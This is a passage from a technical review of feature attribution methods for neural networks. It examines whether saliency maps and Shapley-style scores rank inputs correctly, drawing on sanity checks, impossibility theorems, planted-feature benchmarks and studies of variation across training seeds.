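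Part of the shortfall may still accurately reflect what the network computes. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while attribution methods explain the size of a score. Suppose a network computes the score $10w+3u$, where $w$ is 1 if there is a watermark and −1 otherwise, and $u$ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the bird. The sign of the score always matches $w$, so the network is never wrong. But when $w=u=1$, gradient times input correctly assigns 3/13 of the credit, or 23%, to the bird. High accuracy proves that a network uses the planted feature, but not that its score depends only on that feature.

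The researchers also tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used these words, the only ones that predicted the label. In the first network, these words received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text, so people who read the weights as a ranking of words would miss them. That network combined information from neighbouring words before it applied the attention weights, which may explain how it could use these words while attending mostly to others.

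### Testing methods on networks with random weights

If an attribution method describes what a network has learned, its output should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. Maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when every weight was random.

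The signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input became scrambled almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible, and a ranking by absolute size stayed similar to the original. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or its distance from a baseline, so the shape of the picture remains even when the gradient is meaningless. Relevance rankings usually discard the sign, which changed most clearly when the layers were randomized.

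In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Because of this fault in the method, a user could easily have concluded that the network had learned to recognize the digit.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and reports that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation were sensitive to random weights. However, Chaszczewicz cites work by Yona and Greenfeld, who argue that a similar map after randomization does not prove that a method ignores the weights in general. The architecture of an image network can produce plausible maps for some tasks even without training.

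### Limits that hold for every well-trained network

Some failures follow from how an attribution method is defined. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

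Three functions of one input show the difficulty. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at $x=2$ to equal $f(2)-f(0)$, which is 1 for all three functions.

| Function for $x\ge0$ | Score at $x=2$ | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | none |
| $\tfrac12x$ | 1 | output rises |
| $2x-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | output falls |

A score of zero is no more informative. The function $|x-1|$ equals 1 at both 0 and 2, so its score at $x=2$ is zero even though the output rises with $x$ there.

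The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose a user must decide from the attribution scores whether a model behaves in way A or way B when feature $i$ changes slightly. Let specificity be the lowest probability of recognizing A across all models that behave that way, and let sensitivity be the same for B. Then, for any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood and that the family of models is rich enough, as it is for ReLU networks of reasonable size. The proof constructs two models that behave in the two different ways near the input, then adjusts each one further away so that both receive the same score.

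This result covers the worst case, and ordinary training might not produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. On the seven classification tasks, average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. They tested whether someone could use the scores to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, or if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

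These failures lie in what users infer from a score, which can still be correct by its own definition. Sundararajan and colleagues used the function in the first row of the table to argue for integrated gradients, but the input gradient of zero is the better answer for someone who wants to know what happens if $x$ increases a little. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that users can answer such questions by changing the feature and running the network again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence on ten features with over 90% probability, if the output can't change too abruptly.

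Some graph neural networks produce an explanation along with each prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these networks can reach the lowest possible expected error while giving explanations unrelated to how they arrived at the label.

### Why faithfulness does not show that a network is good

A common faithfulness test removes or inserts the highest-ranked inputs and measures how the output changes. This test can be unreliable because the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with their hand-built network, for which they knew the correct ranking of attribution methods. The correct ranking and the ranking from an insertion test had a rank correlation of 0.42, which fell to 0.02 when they added units that responded unpredictably to unfamiliar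 colours.

Even a perfect faithfulness test can't measure the network's quality, because it compares the scores only with $\hat f$. In the worked example, the network with two inactive units is stuck when the target is $x_1+3x_2x_3$, but it would be the best predictor if the target were $x_1$ plus noise. The result of any faithfulness test is the same in both cases because $\hat f$ and the scores are the same.

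A poor model can be easier to explain faithfully than a good one. In the climate benchmark, gradient times input was exact for the linear regression but only approximate for the much more accurate network.

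## Whether better-fitted networks give more correct rankings

The excess risk limits how wrong a network's observational Shapley values can be, but the limit is too loose for most real problems and doesn't cover the other attribution methods. Experiments therefore have to show how much a better fit improves rankings in practice. They need networks of different quality and a standard for the correct ranking, for which researchers have used everything from planted features to outlines drawn by people.

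### Planted signals among random inputs

Passemiers and colleagues built four datasets of 1,000 cases in which the class depended on two to six planted features, and the other features were random numbers. In the XOR dataset, a case was positive when exactly one of two features was above ½. In the RING dataset, it was positive when two features, plotted against each other, fell on a ring. The third dataset combined the two rules, and the fourth added a noisy sum of two more features. They varied the total number of features from the planted ones alone to 2,048.

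The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, stopping when the error on held-out cases stopped falling. They ranked the features by average absolute score using ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. They scored each ranking by its top-k overlap, the share of the k planted features that appear in the top k places. The table averages this overlap over all the numbers of features tested. That average includes the case with no random features, where any ranking scores 100%, so even a random ranking averages at least 18%.

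| Dataset | Random ranking | Ten attribution methods on the network | LassoNet | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 18% | 23.5–26.5% | 35% | 100% |
| XOR | 18% | 52–55% | 82% | 55% |
| RING+XOR | 20% | 33–36% | 45% | 89% |
| RING+XOR+SUM | 25% | 55–56% | 64% | 85% |

LassoNet is a network that discards features during training, and the random forest column uses the forest's own importance scores.

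Accuracy and recovery mostly went together. On RING, with more than about 32 features, every model except the random forest predicted little better than chance, and the networks' attributions recovered little more than a random ranking would. On XOR, the networks predicted better and recovered more. LassoNet did best at both, with an AUC above 90% for up to 512 features (guessing gives 50%).

The ten attribution methods, all applied to the same networks, differed by less than four percentage points on each dataset. They included Guided Backprop, whose output barely changes when a network's weights are randomized. The narrow range suggests that the number of planted features the rankings recovered depended more on the networks than on the attribution method.

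Prediction accuracy and correct rankings were less closely related on a fifth dataset, where seven features caused the outcome and 74 others were correlated with it through indirect effects. LassoNet had an AUC of 72% and recovered 14% of the causes. One version of CancelOut, another network that selects features, recovered 17% although its AUC was only 56%. The random forest had the highest AUC, 75%, and applying SHAP to it recovered the most causes, but still only 29%. Some of these errors may come from counting only causes as correct, since a good predictor can also use correlated features that don't cause the outcome.

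The experiment can't show that a bad fit caused the bad rankings. Adding random features makes the network harder to train, but it also adds weights, creates more chance correlations, and makes the correct features harder to pick out by luck. Passemiers and colleagues think it highly probable that their networks underfitted or overfitted in some settings. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the bad rankings on RING. Each of the two ring features carries some information about the class by itself, and a simple statistic computed on one feature at a time identified both every time.

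The random forest's difficulty with XOR is a better example of a failed search. It is an optimization error in the strict sense, because a good solution exists and the algorithm misses it. A single decision tree needs only three splits to separate the classes perfectly. But the usual algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit, and splitting on either planted feature leaves both halves with the same mix of classes as before, so a planted feature offers no more immediate benefit than a random one. On RING, where the first split on a planted feature does help, the forest recovered both features every time. Passemiers and colleagues argue for this explanation of the XOR result but did not test it with an algorithm that looks further ahead, and it concerns trees, not neural networks.

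### Correct rankings from poorly fitted networks

A poorly fitted network can still rank its inputs correctly. Suppose a network has learned exactly half of every effect, so that $\hat f=\tfrac12f^*$, where $f^*$ has mean zero. Its excess risk is substantial, at a quarter of the variance of $f^*$, but every gradient and every Shapley value is half its correct size, so the ranking is still correct. The ranking goes wrong only if the network has learned some inputs' effects much less completely than others, or has learned to use inputs that don't matter.

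The results of a simulation by Koenen and Wright fit this reasoning. They created data with 20 independent features, ten of which affected the outcome, and trained networks on samples of different sizes to vary the quality of the fit. For each test case, they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked features were relevant, and repeated the experiment 500 times. When the effects were linear or the features were categorical, the input gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly at every sample size. It also did very well for nonlinear effects, even with little training data. With larger samples, approximations of Shapley values did better on the nonlinear effects.

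The attribution method made a large difference here. Gradient times input handled nonlinear effects very poorly, and methods that compare each case with a single baseline also often misclassified features. These results probably differ from those of Passemiers and colleagues because Koenen and Wright ranked the features separately for each case instead of averaging over the dataset. As a result, relevant features with values near the baseline got low scores.

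In another simulation, Koenen and Wright gave groups of features effects of strength 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They expected networks to learn the weak effects less well, because noise hides them more easily. The scores from integrated gradients and the Shapley-based methods followed the true effects more closely as the effects became stronger. If networks do learn weak effects less well, a moderately bad network will usually rank the strongest inputs correctly and make its mistakes among the weaker ones. This is reassuring only when the effects are separate, as they were in all these simulations, because a strong effect that depends on a combination of inputs can be the last thing a network learns.

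### Changing one setting at a time

*ChaosMining* (2024), a benchmark for data with many irrelevant inputs, comes closer to isolating causes. One part uses 15 formulas with one to ten planted features. The standard set-up has 10,000 cases and 100 irrelevant features, and the network trains for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Each experiment changes one setting, such as the amount of data, the width of the network or the optimizer, and trains the network with five different seeds. The benchmark then compares the network's accuracy with the top-k overlap for four attribution methods.

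In most of these comparisons, the settings that improved predictions also improved the rankings. More data, deeper networks and less noise in the target all made predictions more accurate. Wider networks predicted less accurately, possibly because the extra neurons memorized irrelevant features. Rankings also improved as the network improved during training.

The comparison of optimizers is the most relevant to the claim about poor solutions, because the data and the architecture stayed the same. An optimizer that averages the weights over many steps learned markedly worse than the others. This was largely a failure of optimization, since the other optimizers found better solutions for the same network. The network may not have been at a local minimum, however, and *ChaosMining* suggests oscillating gradients as a possible cause.

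A second part of the benchmark pastes small photographs into larger pictures of noise or flowers. The network has to name the object in the small photograph, so the relevant area is known exactly. The overlap score is the area shared by the photograph and a rectangle around the highest-ranked pixels, divided by the total area the two cover. Two older architectures, AlexNet and VGG13, never did better than guessing among the ten classes, and their overlap scores were about 0.02. Scattered pixels would give the same score, because the rectangle around them would cover nearly the whole picture and the photograph fills only 2% of it. DenseNet121, a newer architecture, reached 83% accuracy and an overlap score of 0.74.

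*ChaosMining* attributes the two failures to the lack of skip connections, which would make them failures of training rather than of the data. This is a clear case of bad networks giving bad rankings, but it isn't worrying, because anyone who checked the accuracy would discard a network that only guesses. A network that predicts moderately well from some of the relevant inputs is more dangerous.

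Better rankings can also produce better networks. *ChaosMining* proposes training a network, removing the lowest-ranked features and retraining, repeating this until only a chosen number of features remain. On the five formulas with the most planted features, this gave more accurate predictions and a better selection of features than the same procedure with traditional models. A correlation between accuracy and correct ranking may therefore arise partly because better rankings improve accuracy. The procedure depends heavily on the first network, since a discarded feature never returns. For the target $x_1+3x_2x_3$, a network with two inactive units gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of zero, so they would be among the first features removed.

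### Rankings that match the most common answer

In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) used 25 real datasets, for which nobody knows the correct ranking. They reduced the accuracy of logistic regressions, tree-based models and additive models by fitting them to smaller and smaller random samples of the training data. At each size they drew 200 samples and compared the resulting rankings. They did not test neural networks.

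One of their measures, trueness, is the share of runs whose top three features match the most common top three. They justify it as an upper limit on the chance of obtaining the correct ranking, since no ranking can occur more often than the most common one. Another measure scores how similar the rankings are, with more weight on the highest places. Both measures rose with accuracy. For rankings of a whole dataset, SHAP on boosted trees did best when accuracy was low, while the coefficients of a logistic regression did best when it was high.

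An upper limit cannot show that a ranking is correct. If umbrella sales came first in all 200 runs of the wheat example, trueness would be 100% even though every ranking was wrong. Sample size could also explain the trend more simply. Small samples differ more from one another than large ones, so they produce both more varied rankings and less accurate models, even if neither causes the other. The results are good evidence that rankings from inaccurate models are unstable, but they tell us little about whether those rankings are wrong.

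### Images with human annotations

Researchers who work with photographs often treat a person's annotation as the correct attribution. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, trained seven architectures on two collections of photographs. One has 11,788 pictures of 200 kinds of bird, each with a box drawn around the bird. The other has 534 pictures, in some of which experts had marked the pixels showing kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. They measured an attribution map's quality as the chance that a random pixel inside the annotation scored higher than a random pixel outside it. A map unrelated to the annotation would score 0.5.

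Across the seven architectures, accuracy and map quality had correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 for birds and 0.67 to 0.79 for trees, depending on the attribution method. The researchers call the relation strong, but with only seven data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations did. For trees, the most accurate network got only six more of the 108 test pictures right than the least accurate.

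More accurate networks did not always have better maps. Inception-V3 was the most accurate network for birds, at 76.5%, but ResNet-50 had better maps with all four attribution methods. SqueezeNet (61% accurate) had better maps than VGG-11 (72%) with three of the four methods. On the tree pictures, every network was at least 92% accurate, but no network's maps scored above 0.63.

A second analysis followed each architecture through 50 epochs of training, so the data and the architecture stayed the same. Map quality rose with accuracy in every case, though the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.97. This is better evidence that learning itself improves the maps. But any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, even if neither depends on the other.

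Jia and colleagues also chose between networks by a weighted average of accuracy and map quality on a small validation set. For six of the seven architectures, at least one weighting led to a network that was more accurate on test pictures than the one chosen by validation accuracy alone. The gains were less than one percentage point, and the best weighting was picked using the test results. Even so, the gains suggest that a network whose maps match the annotation is slightly more likely to generalize.

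### Less accurate networks with better maps

Sometimes the less accurate networks have the better attribution maps. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary image networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from pictures altered slightly to fool them. This training makes a network harder to fool but less accurate on normal pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, and the other four architectures lost 11 to 21 points.

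The researchers checked whether each map's highest point lay inside a box around the main object, and whether a rectangle derived from the map matched that box. The adversarially trained networks did significantly better on both tests with the three gradient-based methods, but the other methods showed no significant difference. The main comparison used pictures that both versions of an architecture had labelled correctly.

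Adversarial training makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input, whereas low error alone doesn't constrain the gradients. The maps can therefore improve because the gradients are smoother, even if the network doesn't use better evidence. These networks also had a different training objective, so their lower accuracy doesn't mean that training failed to find a good solution.

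Network size has no consistent effect on how well attributions match human outlines. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained or fine-tuned 11 networks on three image datasets, with three seeds each. They scored five attribution methods using two measures of overlap with human outlines. Of 90 statistical comparisons of network size, the largest network in a family did best in 11, smaller ones matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were negligible or small.

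One of the measures, rank accuracy, is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, where k is the number of pixels the outline contains. A random ranking would on average score the share of the picture that the outline covers.

| Pictures | Expected score of a random ranking | Rank accuracy, all networks and methods | AUC of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 | 0.98–1.00 |
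| Cats and dogs | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 | 0.85–1.00 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.77–0.87 |

Many maps from very accurate networks matched the outlines barely better than chance. The network with an AUC of 0.85 on cats and dogs had first been trained on chest X-rays and failed to converge on the new task. It was by far the worst network in that group, but its rank accuracy was within the range of the others with all five methods. A network first trained the same way also failed to meet the convergence criterion on the COVID-19 pictures, though its AUC there was 0.98. With Grad-CAM, it had the highest rank accuracy of all 11 networks.

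Cedro and Chlebus varied network size and prior training, so their study does not directly test the effect of accuracy. On two of the three collections, almost all the networks had nearly perfect accuracy, so there was little variation to compare with the maps.

### Why overlap with an outline is a weak measure

An outline shows where an object is, but the correct ranking of inputs depends on which ones the best predictor uses. Nourelahi and colleagues explicitly assume that the evidence for the label lies on the annotated object. But the best predictor might use only part of the object, or might use the background, such as open water behind a seabird.

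A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an outline around a cat covers 30% of a picture, and the best predictor uses only the face, which is a fifth of the cat. A perfect ranking puts all the face pixels first, and every other pixel ties at zero. The face fills 6 of the 30 percentage points that the measure examines. Ties fill the other 24 at random from the remaining 94% of the picture, about a quarter of which belongs to the cat. The expected rank accuracy is therefore

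$$\frac{6+24\times\frac{24}{94}}{30}\approx0.40.$$

A worse network that relied on the whole shape of the cat could score 1. The low scores for cats and dogs could therefore occur with good networks and correct maps, or with bad networks and incorrect maps.

High scores are ambiguous too, because objects in photographs tend to be large and near the centre. Nourelahi and colleagues cite a finding that a simple blob, drawn without a network, passes a standard localization test on about 52% of ImageNet pictures. They removed pictures with very large objects for this reason. Visually prominent areas can also get high scores whatever the network has learned, as the watermark experiment with cats and dogs showed. A low score may come from a flaw in the attribution method.

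Planted features avoid most of these problems, so results from artificial data should count for more in judging the claim. But artificial data seldom contain the correlated inputs and complicated patterns found in real data.

### Agreement among attribution methods

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024) applied nine attribution methods to models that predict whether students will succeed, and measured how far the methods agreed with one another. They report a "very strong correlation" between this agreement and the model's performance.

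This doesn't show that better models have more correct rankings, because methods can agree on a wrong answer. For the target $x_1+3x_2x_3$, the network with two inactive units leads gradients, Shapley values and permutation importance to all rank $x_1$ first, which is wrong about the target. In the network that fits perfectly, the Shapley values always put $x_2$ and $x_3$ above $x_1$. The gradient does the same when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal. When they differ, the sums inside both units are exactly zero, and software normally sets the slope of a ReLU to zero there. The gradient is then zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ and ranks $x_1$ first, so in this example the methods disagree more on the better network.

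A poorly fitted network can produce more agreement between attribution methods because it is simpler. Several methods give identical scores for a linear function when they share a baseline of zero, so they will often agree on a network that has learned only the linear part of a problem. Koenen and Wright also argue that most disagreement comes from differences in baselines rather than in quality. If they are right, agreement depends largely on which methods the researcher compares. Strong disagreement may still be a useful warning, since it shows that at least the order of the features depends on the method.

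### Whether any study isolates a local minimum

None of these studies compares networks at a confirmed local minimum with otherwise identical networks that found a better solution. In most of them, something besides the success of training also changed.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Passemiers and colleagues | number of random features | chance correlations, a harder ranking task |
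| Koenen and Wright | size of the training set | sampling noise |
| *ChaosMining*, formulas | one setting at a time, including the optimizer | for the optimizer, any kind of failed training |
| Liu and Udell | size of the training set | more variation between small samples |
| Jia and colleagues, during training | number of epochs | other changes that come with longer training |
| Nourelahi and colleagues | architecture, adversarial training | smoother gradients |
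| Cedro and Chlebus | network size, prior training | differences in architecture and data |

The comparisons of optimizers and epochs come closest to a direct test, because they keep the data and the architecture fixed. They support the view that incomplete or failed training harms rankings, but they can't show whether the cause is a local minimum, a plateau, or a run that ended too soon.

A researcher could test this more directly by repeating Safran and Shamir's experiments on small ReLU networks, computing attributions for the runs that got stuck and those that did not, and comparing both with the target. The target would have to change, because the original gives its inputs equal importance and so has no correct ranking to recover. The effect might be small, since the stuck networks still fitted well.

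## Why equally accurate networks give different rankings

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Retraining a network with a new seed usually changes its accuracy very little, but it can greatly change the ranking of the inputs. Some researchers suggest that this happens because the runs end in different local minima. If so, retraining experiments would be evidence that where training ends affects which inputs an attribution method names. But networks that all fit the data perfectly can still rank their inputs differently, so disagreement doesn't show that any of them has reached a poor solution.

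### The Rashomon set

On many datasets, a large number of different models can reach almost the same error. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, and *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*. The name refers to several equally plausible accounts with no evidence that favours one of them.

The Rashomon set makes this idea exact. Let $\mathcal F$ be all the functions that a given architecture can compute, $\mathrm{Err}(f)$ the held-out error of $f$, and $\mathrm{Err}^*$ the lowest held-out error in $\mathcal F$. For a chosen tolerance $\delta$,

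$$\mathcal R_\delta=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathrm{Err}(f)\le \mathrm{Err}^*+\delta\}.$$

Nobody can list every member of this set for a neural network. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) approximate it in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training a pool of networks and keeping those within $\delta$ of the best in the pool.

### Two identical inputs

Suppose the agronomist has two rain gauges in the same field that always give the same reading, so $x_1=x_2$. The target is $y=x_1$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Every model of the form

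$$\hat f(x)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$$

then predicts perfectly, whatever the value of $a$. All these models are in the Rashomon set even with a tolerance of zero, but they divide the credit differently.

| Model | Input gradient of $x_1,x_2$ | Permutation importance of $x_1,x_2$ | Observational Shapley values of $x_1,x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.9$ | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.62, 0.02 | half the reading each |
| $a=0.5$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | half the reading each |
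| $a=0.1$ | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.02, 1.62 | half the reading each |

The gradients and permutation importances are faithful in every row, but they rank the gauges in opposite orders in the top and bottom rows. The observational Shapley values are always equal for the two gauges because both carry the same information. Conditional permutation importance is always zero for both because each gauge's reading determines the other's.

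The starting weights decide which model training produces. With a separate weight for each gauge, half the mean squared error is $\tfrac12(1-w_1-w_2)^2$, and its slope is the same for both weights. Every step of gradient descent therefore changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them, $d=w_1-w_2$, never changes. Training ends at

$$w_1=\tfrac12(1+d),\qquad w_2=\tfrac12(1-d),$$

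so the gauge that happened to start with the larger weight ranks first, as long as both final weights are positive. This loss is convex, which means that it has no local minimum worse than the global one.

A second layer makes the starting weights matter more. Suppose each gauge has two successive weights that start out equal to each other, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the products of each gauge's two weights. With small learning steps, $u_1$ and $u_2$ grow at a rate proportional to their own size, so their ratio stays constant. If they start at 0.002 and 0.001, they end at ⅔ and ⅓. With only one layer, the same starting values would end at 0.5005 and 0.4995.

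A more accurate network could expose a poor solution, but not this failure. A network that relies on umbrella sales predicts the harvest worse than one that uses rainfall. But a network that relies on the first gauge alone predicts as well as any network can, and so does one that relies on the second. Accuracy therefore gives the agronomist no reason to prefer either ranking, and the two gauges should arguably rank equally.

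### Correlated inputs and an impossibility theorem

Two inputs don't have to be identical for equally accurate models to rank them differently. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two correlated features that can be exchanged without changing the joint distribution of inputs and target. Exchanging them inside a model gives another model with the same expected error and the two attribution scores swapped. If the architecture treats its inputs alike, any model that ranks one of the features higher therefore has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks the other higher.

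They go on to prove that no ranking can have all of the following properties when models disagree in this way:

- It is faithful to every model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same whichever model training produces.
- It is complete, which in this theorem means that it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for every model. But at least one model gives the other feature the higher score, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Allowing ties avoids the contradiction. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean.

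One study gives the example of a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model can change which of the two is the main reason for refusing a loan. The study also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of them.

Caraker and colleagues report that observational Shapley values still fail when the correlated features have equal causal effects. The features' scores then tie under the best predictor, and small errors in trained models can break the tie in either direction. However, excess risk still limits how much the scores can differ between networks. If two networks have excess risks of $\varepsilon_1^2$ and $\varepsilon_2^2$, their scores for any feature differ by at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ in root-mean-square terms, so networks that are all close to $f^*$ can disagree only slightly by this measure.

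Equally accurate networks are not necessarily close to $f^*$. Suppose the target is $x_1+x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One network computes $x_1$ and another computes $x_2$. Both have an error of 1 and explain half of the variance, but their rankings are opposite. If a researcher's pool contained only networks like these, all of them would belong to the Rashomon set, because the tolerance is measured from the best network in the pool. Retraining experiments can therefore include both poor solutions and harmless alternatives, and researchers can't tell them apart by their similar accuracy.

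### Image networks trained from different seeds

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained models repeatedly on handwritten digits from MNIST and on 77,483 chest X-rays with or without fluid in the lungs. They kept the architecture and the data the same but changed the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate, which is the share of neurons randomly switched off during training.

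To compare two networks, they trained a logistic regression to tell which of the two had produced a given set of attribution scores. If $M$ is the accuracy of this classifier, the consistency over all pairs of networks is

$$C=1-\text{average of }2\,|M-0.5|.$$

$C$ is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it always identifies the network. The table gives the results for SHAP scores.

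| Model | Images | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | digits | 94% | 0.94 |
| Fully connected network | digits | 98% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network with two convolutional layers | digits | 99% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | digits | 99% | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | digits | 99% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks | X-rays | 81% | 0.34 |

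The most consistent model was the least accurate on the digits. Integrated gradients gave even lower consistency than SHAP for the networks tested with both methods, including 0.17 for DenseNet-121.

However, consistency can be near zero even when the rankings are identical. Suppose one network always gives three features scores of 3, 2 and 1, and another always gives them 3.01, 2 and 1. A classifier can tell the two apart every time, so $C=0$. Watson and colleagues chose this measure to detect small differences. In their maps for three X-rays, the differences between two networks covered the lungs and heart as well as the background, so at least some of the changes were in medically relevant places.

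The measure can also miss large differences. If one network relies only on the first rain gauge and another only on the second, gradient times input gives them scores of $(x,0)$ and $(0,x)$. Both sets of scores average zero, so a logistic regression fitted to many cases can do little better than guess. $C$ is then close to 1 even though the rankings are opposite. Müller et al. (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, also found that the choice of metric matters when comparing explanations of equally good models.

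Watson and colleagues also tested whether the attribution methods were at fault. One metric, infidelity, measures how badly the scores predict the change in a network's output when its input changes. Another, sensitivity, measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Across the models, infidelity correlated with consistency at 0.4 and sensitivity at −0.3. Watson and colleagues concluded that such metrics can't detect inconsistency between networks, and that if the scores are faithful, the inconsistency must come from training.

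The weak correlations are unsurprising because each test compares the scores with one network at a time. In the rain gauge example, the scores for both networks would have perfect infidelity results, but their rankings would still be opposite.

### Noise larger than the signal

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, used a measure that is easier to interpret. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset and calculated the average attribution map $\mu$ for each picture. They then compared the size of this average with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the individual maps around it:

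$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the differences between the networks' maps are larger than what the maps have in common. The ratio also gives a rough estimate of how similar two networks' maps are. If each map is the average plus independent noise, the expected similarity is about $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$, where 1 means the maps are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column of the table applies this formula to the ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured for three architectures on two collections of photographs.

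| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate similarity of two maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Input gradient | 0.44–0.59 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58–0.74 | 0.25–0.36 |
| LIME | 0.61–1.00 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.25 | 0.27–0.61 |
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 0.82–3.17 | 0.40–0.91 |

Only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1, and it fell below 1 in some settings. SHAP did worst, and some of its noise may come from approximating the Shapley values.

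The networks were about equally accurate, with validation accuracy ranging only from 87.4% to 89.1% for ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Yet for one picture of a golf ball, the input gradients of two networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped with the average map. The researchers picked such examples by hand to show how large the variation can be, so the ratios are better evidence of what is typical. High noise could also be fine speckle that doesn't change which object stands out. Woerl and colleagues checked this on four pictures with a measure of structural similarity, which ranked the methods in much the same order.

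They conclude only that some maps must be incomplete, not that the maps are wrong. If one network uses a dog's ears and another its legs, each map can be correct about its own network, but neither shows everything in the picture that identifies a dog.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Some random choices in training affect rankings more than others. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights in one pool, only the order of the data in another, only the neurons that dropout switched off in a third, and everything at once in a fourth. They used two image datasets and three tabular datasets, including one with 617 acoustic measurements of spoken letters.

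For each pool, they formed Rashomon sets with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. They then compared pairs of networks that gave the same input the same label. If $T_k(f)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features for network $f$, the top-k overlap of two networks is

$$S_k=\frac{|T_k(f_1)\cap T_k(f_2)|}{k}.$$

On the tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, and higher when only the data order or the dropout varied. It also tended to be low in the pool where everything varied. The order of the pools was broadly the same for input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, and for values of $k$ from 5% to 25% of the features.

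The rain gauge example suggests one reason for this. Because the two gauges always agree, every training case changes their weights by the same amount, so only the starting weights can favour one gauge, whatever the order of the cases. Real features are rarely identical, so the order of the data can have some effect, but the starting weights can have more effect on which of two similar features the network relies on.

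On images, the differences between the pools were smaller. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks learn similar visual features in every run, but they could not test this because they used one architecture for the tables and another for the images. They also suggest that agreement by chance may be part of the reason, because the top 10% of a colour image in their data contains about 307 values and the top 10% of a small table only a few. This is less plausible, since two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, whatever the number of features.

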